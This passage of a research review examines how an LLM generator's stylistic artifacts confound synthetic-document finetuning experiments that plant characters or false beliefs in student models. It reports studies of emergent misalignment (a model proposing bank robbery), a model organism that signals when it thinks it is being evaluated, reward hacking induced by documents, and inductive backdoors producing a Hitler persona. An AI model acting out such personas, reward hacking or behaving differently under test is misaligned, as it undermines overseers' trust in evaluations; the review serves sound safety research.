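# Generator artifacts as confounds in LLM-written synthetic training corpora

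## What a planted-character corpus is and how its author can confound it

A planted-character corpus is a collection of texts that all take for granted a character or belief that researchers chose in advance. Researchers fine-tune a language model, the *student*, on the corpus and then test whether it behaves as the character would. Another language model, the *generator*, usually writes the texts, because one experiment can need tens of thousands of them. The generator also adds unrequested patterns, such as habitual turns of phrase, a few recurring names for invented people, and the tone of a helpful assistant. Patterns that come from the generator rather than the intended content are called *generator artifacts*. If the student behaves differently after training, the cause may be the planted character or the artifacts.

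### Pretraining, fine-tuning and personas

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model receives the opening of a document (a news article, a forum thread, a piece of code) and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective body of text. To make a chat assistant, AI companies add a stage called post-training, in which the texts are dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and the optimiser favours the kind of reply the company wants.

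*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training mostly picks out one, the Assistant, and refines it. People and characters produce most of what happens in text, so a model has to represent them to predict text well. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference and David secretly wants the same job, the model has to represent what David wants. The characters it learns to simulate are called *personas*, which are consistent patterns of behaviour, belief and style.

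The account also covers what a single training example does. If the reply y follows the prompt x, the question is what sort of character would say y in response to x, and training moves the Assistant towards that sort of character. This amounts to an informal use of Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Here P(c) is the weight the model gave to character c before the example, and P(y | x, c) is the chance that this character would reply to x with y. The formula matches the general pattern of some odd results, though nobody claims that the optimiser computes it.

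The best known of these is *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money. They decomposed the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million directions and looked for those that had grown stronger. Adding one of these, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The same direction is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a persona that was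 already there.

Marks and colleagues also point to experiments that bear more directly on how a corpus is worded. Researchers kept the same insecure code as training data but changed the user's prompt to ask for it, and the broad misalignment went away. In the formula, an obliging assistant is likely to write insecure code when asked and unlikely to write it otherwise, so the same reply is evidence for a different character. If the framing around a text can change what a model learns from it, there is no reason to assume that a generator's style has no effect.

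The account may well be incomplete, and its proponents acknowledge that current tools may find representations reused from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would tilt the evidence in its favour. It also doesn't say how coherent the selected persona should be. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) explored this gap with six harmful datasets in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. Some of the student models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned every time.

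### Why experimenters plant characters

Nobody knows which documents in a pretraining corpus formed a given persona, so when a researcher claims to have found a persona inside a model, or to have traced where it came from, there is no ground truth to check the claim against. Researchers can create that ground truth by planting a character. They write the character down before training the model, then test whether a method recovers what they wrote. A model deliberately trained to have a known property is called a *model organism*.

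Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a planted-character corpus that this report uses as an example throughout. They wanted to know whether a researcher can tell from a model's internal activity that it has recognised a test. To check any such method, they needed to know which prompts the model had recognised as tests. So they invented a company, Guild AI, whose "X100" models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are under evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the documents about this company, and the student model trained on them was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. If the student takes on the character, the sign shows when it thinks it is being tested.

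The documents describe X100, and the student has to turn that description into behavior. The ability to act on information that appeared in training but not in the prompt is called *out-of-context learning*. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it responded in German, although it had never trained on an example of Pangolin doing so. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports a similar effect for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to reward hack, but didn't demonstrate it, could raise or lower how often the model did it.

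### How synthetic document finetuning works

The standard way to plant a character or belief is *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF). In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write documents that refer to a chosen proposition, then train the student on these documents as if they were more pretraining data. The writing goes through several stages, and the generator makes choices at nearly all of them.

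The researchers begin with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the proposition is true. It covers background and consequences so that the documents don't contradict one another. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, in which someone has to decide whether a year is still the same length. For X100, the universe context describes Guild AI, its models and their habit with the section sign. The researchers then extract a list of key facts from it, 11 for X100.

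For each fact, the generator then proposes types of document in which the fact might naturally come up, such as news articles, academic papers or textbooks. It proposes specific ideas for each type and writes full documents for each idea. Donnelly and colleagues used 75 types per fact, 40 ideas per type and up to 10 documents per idea. This gave them 33,000 ideas in total and a final corpus of 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens, with an average of about five documents per idea and 550 tokens per document. The hierarchy of facts, types and ideas adds variety, because the model would otherwise keep reusing a few types and ideas. Documents written from the same idea, though, differ only because of random sampling.

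A language model then critiques each draft and revises it to be more realistic and consistent. Results from this step show how easily a fault in the drafts can be mistaken for a finding about belief. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic first reported that revision substantially increased the student's belief in the planted fact. In June 2025 they found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context. Some drafts were therefore inconsistent, and revision had been correcting the inconsistencies. After they fixed the bug, revision had a more modest benefit.

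Two more steps concern the training itself. Slocum and colleagues put a fixed tag in front of every synthetic document, and they add an equal number of ordinary web pages to the mix. Without these measures the student brings up the planted fact in answer to unrelated questions. The tag is masked in the loss, meaning that the student reads it but gets no training in producing it. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T the loss is

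L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the document only. It weights all of those tokens equally. A token that states X100's rule counts for as much as a token in a stock opening sentence, and the student gets better at predicting both.

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each planted fact. The synthetic half was about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per fact to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. Human authors could not write that many documents at that price, which explains much of the method's appeal.

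SDF remains in regular use beyond the X100 work. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the same document pipeline with more facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ten thousand false facts, each with a few hundred documents, and they trained Qwen3-8B to believe whichever fact they placed in a tag in the prompt. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents about the models' own intended values to improve how assistants generalise from alignment training. Artifacts in such corpora therefore no longer concern only people who build model organisms.

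### How the generator confounds the comparison

A *confound* is a factor that varies together with the cause under study and could produce the same result by itself. In the X100 experiment, the researchers' description of X100 shapes the content of the documents. GPT-4.1 also shapes the content, because it fills in the details, and it influences the style. Content and style can each affect the student's behaviour. The researchers are interested in the effect of content, but every document also carries GPT-4.1's style, so a student trained on documents about X100 has also been trained on some 90 million tokens of GPT-4.1's writing.

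A little algebra shows why the obvious comparison cannot separate the two. Write B(c, s) for the rate of some behaviour, where c is 1 if the student's training text contained the character and 0 if not, and s is 1 if the text had the generator's style and 0 if not. The untrained model stands in for B(0, 0), and so does a model that trained only on web text. Then

B(1, 1) − B(0, 0) = [B(1, 0) − B(0, 0)] + [B(0, 1) − B(0, 0)] + interaction

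The first bracket is the effect of the character alone, the second is the effect of the style alone, and the interaction is whatever the two do together beyond the sum of those effects. The experiment measures only the left-hand side, so the three terms on the right remain unknown. More documents from the same generator, or more training runs, will make the measurement more precise but won't separate the terms. To separate them, researchers need text that has the character or the style but not both, such as documents by the same generator without the character, or human-written documents that include the character.

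This has already made published results harder to interpret. In the emergent-misalignment experiments on GPT-4o, every dataset of bad advice produced more misalignment than the dataset of insecure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the gap to the shared process that generated the advice datasets. They also mention that a student trained on code tends to answer in code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. Because the advice and code datasets differed in both subject and generation process, the comparison cannot separate the two effects or show that bad advice reveals more about a character than bad code does.

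The split that Weckauff and colleagues found may have the same weakness. Their students trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the description of a misaligned AI as the one that fit them better in 96 to 100% of trials. The students trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice never chose it, although in ten attempts per question they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions respectively. Weckauff and colleagues attribute the difference to the subject of the training data. But the financial, sports and medical datasets all come from one earlier publication, and the other three come from two different ones. The data's origin and its subject therefore fit the split equally well, and six datasets are too few to separate their effects.

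The generator that writes the training data can also write the test data. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the rate at which the student acted on facts it had never trained on rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on ten thousand facts. They note that these unseen facts came from the same synthetic generator as the training facts. The trend held on false facts from two public datasets, but the rates were lower. Some of the gap could come from the student's familiarity with how one generator invents facts, though the public facts may simply be harder to believe.

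### Three kinds of artifact

Generator artifacts differ in how deep they sit in the text, and so in how hard they are to remove.

The most superficial artifacts are in phrasing and rhythm. Slocum and colleagues print a sample from a variant of their pipeline that writes chats instead of documents. The sample, which plants the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F, calls the temperature "not a suggestion, but an established technical protocol" and, a few lines later, "not just a temperature, but a precise thermal engineering approach". Nothing about baking requires the same construction twice in one answer, and an editor could rewrite such sentences without changing any claim.

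A generator can also repeat names, numbers and plots, which paraphrasing its sentences would not remove. When asked for an engineer at Guild AI, it may give the same surname in document after document. It may also reuse the same product launch date or the same story of an auditor who notices the odd sign. This is one form of *mode collapse*, a generator's tendency to return to a few outputs where many would do. The student can learn these details as facts, although the researchers never chose them. If the student later gives that surname for X100's lead engineer, it has learned a pattern in the corpus, and the universe context may include no such person.

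Assistant framing is the artifact that is hardest to tell from character. Generators are chat assistants, and even their forum posts and diary entries can come out balanced, tidy and helpful, with headings and a closing offer of more information. This tone matters when the student will later play an assistant. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that runs from the Assistant at one end to very different characters at the other, with helpful professionals close to the Assistant's end. On the persona-selection account, millions of tokens in a helpful professional voice could shift a student along that direction whatever the documents are about. Style is also part of a persona, so an artifact of tone can't be cleanly separated from a trait. If the researchers planned a courteous character, the generator's own courtesy is an artifact that matches the plan, and the student's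 later courtesy is only weak evidence that the planned character caused it.

### Three errors

Researchers can mistakenly credit the planted character with behaviour that the generator's style caused. The risk depends on what they measure. Donnelly and colleagues chose a sign with no prior link to evaluation, and GPT-4.1's ordinary prose seems unlikely to lead a student to print § at the right moments. If they had planted caution or warmth, a student might have picked up either one from the generator's tone. Training on synthetic documents can also change things that no one planted. Sutradhar and Roger found that students trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones. The invented content may have caused this rather than the style, but in either case the difference from the untrained model reflects more than the planted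 fact.

A researcher can also miss a character that the student did learn if it appears only in the presence of some cue. The X100 student printed the sign on 0.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench with no system prompt, 5.0% when told in the system prompt that it was an X100 model, and 94.3% when also told that this was an evaluation. On the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, it printed the sign 90.8% of the time with no system prompt. Anyone who had tried only HarmBench without a system prompt would have concluded that the planting had failed. These figures do not measure the effect of the documents alone, because Donnelly and colleagues had already put the student through two further rounds of training that reinforced the sign.

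In that case the cue belongs to the character, since X100 is supposed to react to tests. But the generator's style can also become a cue, and the usual training mix of half web text and half synthetic text encourages this. Every document in the generator's style is about the character and almost no other document is, so the style gives the student a very dependable signal. Sutradhar and Roger addressed one version of this problem by adding documents about true facts, so that their tag would not come to signal falsehood. The problem can also affect evaluation. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic generate their test questions automatically from the universe contexts. If a language model's phrasing triggers a planted belief, these questions will elicit it more readily than ordinary users' questions would.

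The remaining error is to find a direction inside the model that separates the trained student from the original, or planted statements from ordinary ones, and take it for the mechanism of the persona when it is only a trace of the corpus. Slocum and colleagues faced this problem when they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell planted false facts from true statements. A probe might succeed because the model represents the facts as false, or because the facts arrived in text with an unusual distribution of tokens. So they planted true facts through the same pipeline, so that synthetic origin alone would no longer identify the false ones. When they removed the planted true facts, the probes caught more of the false ones about past events, as one would expect if part of the signal came from the text's synthetic origin.

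They also found that one of these probes used a feature for how normal a statement seems, besides features for truth and falsehood. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference, and they caution that telling planted facts from genuine ones in this way need not mean that the model disbelieves the planted ones. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting every detection method to the original Qwen model, which had never seen a document about X100, and only then applying the methods to the student. The methods therefore could not succeed by recognising GPT-4.1's prose. None of them reliably recovered the student's recognition of tests.

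## How reliably text can be traced to the language model that wrote it

Researchers can check a corpus for generator artifacts before training a student model on it. One way is to have several generators respond to the same prompts, then train a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. If the classifier does better than chance, the generators' outputs differ systematically.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

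Those models are now old, but the result holds for newer ones. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared models from eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1, which generated the X100 corpus. Its classifier was right 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The drop from the earlier result doesn't show that models have become more alike, because this study had more candidates to tell apart, only about 640 training responses per model, and a simpler classifier.

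### How the classifier works

Sun and colleagues started from an existing language model that turns a text x into a list of numbers, h(x). They added a layer that computes one score per candidate author and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i | x) = exp(wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h(x) + bⱼ)

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ and bᵢ, and a small set of weights added to the language model, so that the classifier assigns a higher probability to the true author. No one specifies which features matter, so the classifier can use any difference that helps identify the author.

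The accuracy also puts a number on how far apart two generators are. Suppose generators P and Q each write half of the texts. The best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

½ + ½ · TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of texts. It runs from 0 for identical generators to 1 for generators whose outputs never overlap. A measured accuracy of a therefore implies a distance of at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o from Claude 99.3% of the time, which puts the distance on their prompts at 0.986 or more. A low accuracy is less informative, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

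Simple instructions to the generator don't remove the differences. With four smaller open-weight chat models, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues asked for a single short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. Changing how the generator samples its words has little effect either. Accuracy at telling apart responses that one Llama model had produced under different sampling methods never exceeded 60%, where chance was 50%. Raising the temperature to get more varied documents will therefore probably leave their style much the same.

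### What gives the author away

To find out which features the classifier relies on, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What they did to the responses | Accuracy on five chat models (chance 20%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% |
| Removed punctuation, markup and other special characters | 95.1% |
| Also shuffled the words | 88.9% |
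| Also shuffled the letters | 39.1% |
| Kept only the markup | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice accounts for much of the accuracy, since a classifier can still identify the model almost nine times in ten when a response's words are shuffled. The most telling phrases are ordinary ones. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Openings are especially revealing, and the first token alone gave an accuracy of around 50%. GPT-4o also tended to use headers and bold text where Claude used plain lists.

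Grammar is another source of evidence. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg et al., 2024) counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech (for example, determiner, adjective, noun) and trained a standard classifier built from decision trees on the counts. On one dataset, the classifier distinguished text by people, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, an older Google model, with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.96 for all three. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The texts were roughly 300 to 500 words long, about the length of an X100 document. The classifier stayed accurate on new subjects but was less accurate on text from a model missing from its training data, so a detector built for one generator may miss the artifacts of another.

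McGovern and colleagues found chat models easier to detect than the models they were built from, even though the chat models' part-of-speech frequencies were slightly closer to those of human text. This matters for synthetic corpora because chat models write nearly all of them.

### How much survives rewriting

After GPT-4o mini paraphrased every response, the source model was still identifiable 91.4% of the time, as the table shows. This suggests that rewriting a corpus may not remove the traces of the model that wrote it. Sun and colleagues infer that meaning identifies a model more than exact wording does, but that may go too far, since a paraphrase can keep many of the original words. Modarres and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase their responses. Those paraphrases evidently kept much of the original wording, because a classifier that used only words and character sequences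 still reached 68.2%, down from 80.1%, while one based on a general-purpose representation of meaning reached 57.8%.

More thorough cleaning makes the source model harder to identify. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the full responses, cut words from both ends, and removed formatting, capitalization and punctuation. Accuracy in identifying the model with all the features combined fell to 55.9%, still more than four times chance.

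How well a classifier traces rewritten text also depends on whether it was trained on such text. When McGovern and colleagues tested a detector of machine text against DIPPER, a model that paraphrases text to evade detection, its F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.761. This drop shows that paraphrasing weakened the cues the detector had learned. Sun and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on the paraphrases, which let them measure what information remained. Anyone who uses a classifier to check a style ablation should likewise retrain it on the rewritten corpus.

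How much style a generator adds depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the author of 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice and 87.8% of creative texts, but only 35.9% of texts that models had rewritten from a given passage and 39.4% of those they had synthesised from given sources. Each task had only 40 prompts, and the classifier had been trained on other collections of prompts, so unfamiliar material may explain some of the drop. Still, a model plausibly has less room for its own habits when it works from supplied text. In synthetic document finetuning, the generator receives the facts but makes up most of the rest, so its documents are probably closer to the creative texts than to the rewritten ones.

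### Where the differences come from

Differences in training data seem to be the main reason text can be traced to the model that wrote it. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) reports that text from six public models without chat training could be traced to the right model 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. The accuracy was lower for models the researchers trained from scratch on the same data. It was 55.6% for three models of different sizes and 46.1% for three that differed only in their random seed, against 33.3% by chance. The seed set the starting weights and the order of the training data, and the effects of each faded as training went on.

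An experimenter who wants a second generator with different artifacts should therefore probably choose one from another developer. Two sizes of the same model are likely to share more artifacts, though not all. Modarres and colleagues could tell pairs of Llama models apart 61% to 72% of the time.

Those figures are for single responses, but a corpus contains many. If a two-way classifier correctly classifies 60% of documents and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 documents from the same generator would be right about 98% of the time. A difference that is hard to detect in one document can therefore be easy to detect in a corpus the size of X100's, and the student trains on the whole corpus.

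### A narrower range than human writing

Artifacts also include what a generator leaves out. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave language models the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles or the first 180 words of news stories and had them write the rest. For threads from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, the models got only the title. The generated texts therefore covered roughly the same subjects as the originals.

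They compared the results with the human originals on five measures: reading level, parse tree depth, the variety of grammatical relations in a sentence, the variety of phrase types in a sentence, and the Yngve score. The Yngve score is the average number of left branches on the path from the top of a parse tree to each word, and it is high for sentences that open with a long clause as their subject. Scores varied less for the Llama models' text than for the human text in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and source, all except parse depth on the forum answers. On most measures where the human text had a long tail of unusually complex sentences, the tail was also smaller in the models' text.

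The averages also shifted. News and encyclopedia text mostly became more complex, while forum answers, which were already simple, stayed the same or became simpler on several measures. The models seem to exaggerate a genre's traits as well as reduce its variety. A human corpus pools the habits of thousands of writers, so some loss of variety is expected when one model replaces them. The models in this study, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, are also well behind current ones.

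Readers could see some of these habits. The Llama 2 version of Wikipedia's article on the letter A ended by calling A "an important and versatile letter". Rewritten news stories ended like sales copy and included quotations from well-known people, including Warren Buffett, that weren't in the originals.

### A suspected artifact in a safety benchmark

None of this shows that a generator's style changes how another model behaves. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, report a possible case in a model that was reading synthetic text rather than training on it. BELLS-O is a benchmark for supervision systems, the filters that flag harmful requests to a chatbot. Of its 1,100 harmful prompts, the researchers wrote 300, took 420 from existing datasets and had an uncensored version of a Mistral model write the other 380. In their first run, a small Mistral model, Ministral 3B, ranked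 first by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. They suspected that it was picking up a fingerprint in the prompts written by the other Mistral model.

To test this, Waibl and colleagues trained a paraphraser to turn Mistral-style prompts back into more human-like phrasing. The paraphraser was not one of the evaluated systems. After it rewrote the 380 prompts, Ministral's score fell to about 94%, and no other system's score changed much. They take this as evidence against the simpler explanation that paraphrasing made the prompts harder for every system.

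The three-point drop is small, about 33 prompts if the percentages refer to the harmful ones. The fingerprint also can't explain most of the original score, because even if Ministral had caught all 380 Mistral-written prompts, it would have needed to catch about 95% of the others to reach 97% overall.

Paraphrasing may also have changed more than style. In the example Waibl and colleagues print, the original prompt states a plan to overdose, but the paraphrase refers only to not waking up. A small model could miss that euphemism where larger ones would not. They also investigated Ministral because its score was unusually high, so some decline on reworded prompts would be unsurprising even without a fingerprint.

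They later compared 24 systems on the released dataset and found no special advantage for the Mistral family. Most systems did slightly better on the synthetic prompts than on the rest, with a median gap of 2.8 points. The gaps for the four Mistral-family systems ran from 1.2 to 4.9 points, each with a margin of error of about 3 to 6 points. But all the synthetic prompts in this check had already gone through the paraphraser, so the result would be the same whether paraphrasing had removed a fingerprint or the fingerprint had never helped Ministral.

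The later scores also can't be compared with the first run, which used an earlier evaluation setup. In the later results, Ministral detected 91.2% of the prompts that Mistral hadn't written, so even a perfect score on the synthetic ones would have given it only 94.2% overall.

The largest gaps, 19.6 and 12.2 points, were for two Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had shortlisted the synthetic prompts, and Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models. A model may therefore bias a dataset even if it only selects the text. Pipelines for synthetic documents often use models to review drafts as well as to write them.

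The fingerprint explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model's three-point drop. A stronger test would compare several Mistral and non-Mistral systems on the original and paraphrased prompts under the same setup, then repeat the comparison with prompts from a second generator.

### Detectable style and what a student learns

Models trained on another model's text pick up its style. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on a Llama model's responses and the other on a Gemma model's responses to the same prompts. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy on that pair fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance was 50%. These experiments measured how the trained models wrote, not whether their beliefs or character had changed.

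A classifier's accuracy can't settle that question, because it reflects every difference that helps identify the author, however trivial. If two corpora were identical except that every document in one began with "Certainly", their total variation distance would be 1, the maximum, yet students trained on them might differ only in how they open an answer. Suzuki and colleagues similarly think that models trained on the same data are unlikely to cause much trouble in practice, because they differ mainly in word frequencies. Conversely, an invented expert's name, which a student can learn as fact, would add little to a classifier's accuracy if it recurred in only a small share of the documents.

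## Fictitious chatbots, archaic bird names and characters tied to a format

Researchers have to train a student model to find out whether a generator's style changes behaviour. The easiest experiments to interpret are those that try to give the student a character anyone can recognise, such as a chatbot that answers in German, a speaker from the nineteenth century, or a historical figure with a known biography. These experiments differ in how much of the training text a language model wrote.

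### Descriptions of invented chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots with one task each, including the German-speaking Pangolin mentioned earlier. Aardvark gave a country's international calling code, Raccoon gave the antonym of an adjective, and Albatross answered incorrectly. The training text described these tasks but did not demonstrate them. At test time the prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the student scored a point only if its reply carried out that chatbot's task.

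Berglund and colleagues first trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot. The model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. When they kept the size of the training set fixed, accuracy was about zero without paraphrases, but clearly higher than the untrained model's when paraphrases made up 10% of the set.

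A likely reason is that a student can predict 300 identical sentences by memorising one string of words, so training doesn't push it to connect Pangolin with German in other contexts. Three hundred different sentences have little in common except the fact. Berglund and colleagues did not settle on an explanation, but they noticed that word order matters. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict Smith's name when a sentence began with the mayor of Icardsville. Paraphrases that reorder a sentence can supply the missing direction, from description to name. The hierarchy of document types in synthetic document finetuning extends this idea by varying whole documents.

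Recalling a description was also easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models could learn to recall what a chatbot did, but larger models were better at imitating the chatbot. When the prompt identified a chatbot only by its maker, the student had to combine two facts from separate documents, and the best model scored 9%.

Because ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, the texts being compared differed in both variety and wording. The text without paraphrases repeated the original sentences, while the text with them was more varied and in ChatGPT's words. ChatGPT also sometimes added extraneous information. But Berglund and colleagues checked by hand that no paraphrase gave an example of the task, and ChatGPT's prose style is a poor explanation for a student that answers in German or recites calling codes, so the students did act on the descriptions. Only Quokka, which answers everything with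 "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", had a task close to a chat assistant's own stock phrases.

It remains unknown whether 300 paraphrases written by people or another model would have worked equally well. The effects of ChatGPT's authorship and of variety could be separated by testing one set that repeats a single ChatGPT sentence 300 times, which has the authorship without the variety, and another set of varied human paraphrases.

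Another of their experiments did control for the generator. They trained one copy of a small LLaMA model on the full set of descriptions and another on the same set without the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than 10% of the data. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies to write movie reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for positive sentiment and a further 10 for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 steps, the copy trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. The other copy never learned to write in German, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. ChatGPT had paraphrased the training text for both, so its style can't explain the gap. Apart from a small difference in length, the reduced set is a *matched control corpus*, meaning text by the same generator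 in the same formats but without the target character.

Later experiments gave the student models no description. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts two such results. In one, models inferred a concept from training examples that each only partly identified it. In the other, models trained to make risky choices called themselves risky when asked.

### Archaic bird names

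Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a character into GPT-4.1 with almost no text. In each training example, a user asks for a bird species and the assistant replies with a name that ornithologists no longer use, taken from John James Audubon's early nineteenth-century work *The Birds of America*. Afterward, GPT-4.1 behaved in conversations unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph when asked about recent inventions. Models trained on modern bird names in the same format did not make this shift.

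This design leaves little room for generator artifacts. The answers are only a few words long, with no opening sentence, headings or closing offer of help, and the names come from a book printed long before language models existed. If a language model helped compile the list, it could have influenced which names were included, but not their wording. The modern-name control also rules out explanations based on anything the two datasets share, including the question, the brevity of the answers and the subject of birds, which leaves the age of the names.

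The result is also a reason to take generator artifacts seriously. An archaic name and a modern one can refer to the same species, so the two datasets can differ in wording but contain the same facts about the birds. In that sense the archaic names are a matter of style, yet they changed what the student presented as the present day. A generator's stock phrases may be a weaker hint about who is speaking than a name from Audubon, but the experiment shows that word choice in training data can affect more than the student's word choice.

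A related dataset from the same line of work has since produced its effect in another model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to name a city when asked for a place related to a number, such as Danzig for 91. None of the training text was nationalist, but the model began to produce German nationalism and material from imperial and Nazi-era history unprompted. The answers are again too short to contain much prose.

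However, longer exposure to old writing doesn't always produce old beliefs. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on general text and then on geocentric (Earth-centred) astronomy. Explicitly geocentric statements fell from 3.3% of its outputs before the second stage to 1.9% after it. The main change was a large increase in the hedged, speculative manner of scholastic writing. In a Qwen model trained on the same corpus, premodern ways of explaining things rose from about 31% to 65% of outputs, but geocentric statements rose only from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. The models were continuing passages, so these results are not directly comparable with a chat assistant's answers, but they show that a student can pick up the manner of a corpus much more readily than its claims. An evaluation of a nineteenth-century persona should therefore score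 old-fashioned diction separately from beliefs about the date or recent inventions.

Training on machine-written text can also produce a nineteenth-century persona, even when the text contains no archaic names. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for datasets that look like ordinary assistant training data but cause an unrelated change in behaviour. One target behaviour was responding as if in the nineteenth century. One method has a language model write about 150 prompts and answers from a short specification, trains a small Qwen model on them, scores the result and revises the specification. Others rewrite or filter existing data.

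The search produced 6,575 datasets across eight behaviours, and many also worked on other model families and sizes. Machine-learning researchers trying to predict a behaviour from a sample of 64 datasets were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same sample.

Ye and colleagues optimised the datasets for these effects, so the number they report is poor evidence of how often ordinary synthetic text has side effects. But it does show that reading through a corpus is a weak check on what a model will learn from it. The bird names are easier to interpret because their source and control are both simple. Human sources may not work for every persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) could not reliably induce emergent misalignment with human-written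 documents, but they did induce it with synthetic prompts and answers derived from those documents.

### Ninety facts about one person

Betley and colleagues also planted a character through facts that a student has to piece together. They wrote 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography as questions and short answers, for instance that the assistant's favourite composer is Wagner. Each fact is harmless on its own and fits many other people, and Hitler's name never appears. A student trained on all of them still took on the Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

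The bird names all point to the same period through the same kind of cue, whereas the biographical facts concern different subjects and only their combination points to one man. The version of Bayes' rule from the persona-selection account describes how that could work. Let c be the historical figure, a the ordinary Assistant and D a set of prompts xᵢ with replies yᵢ. If the facts are independent once the character is given, then

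log [P(c | D) / P(a | D)] = log [P(c) / P(a)] + Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, c) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, a)]

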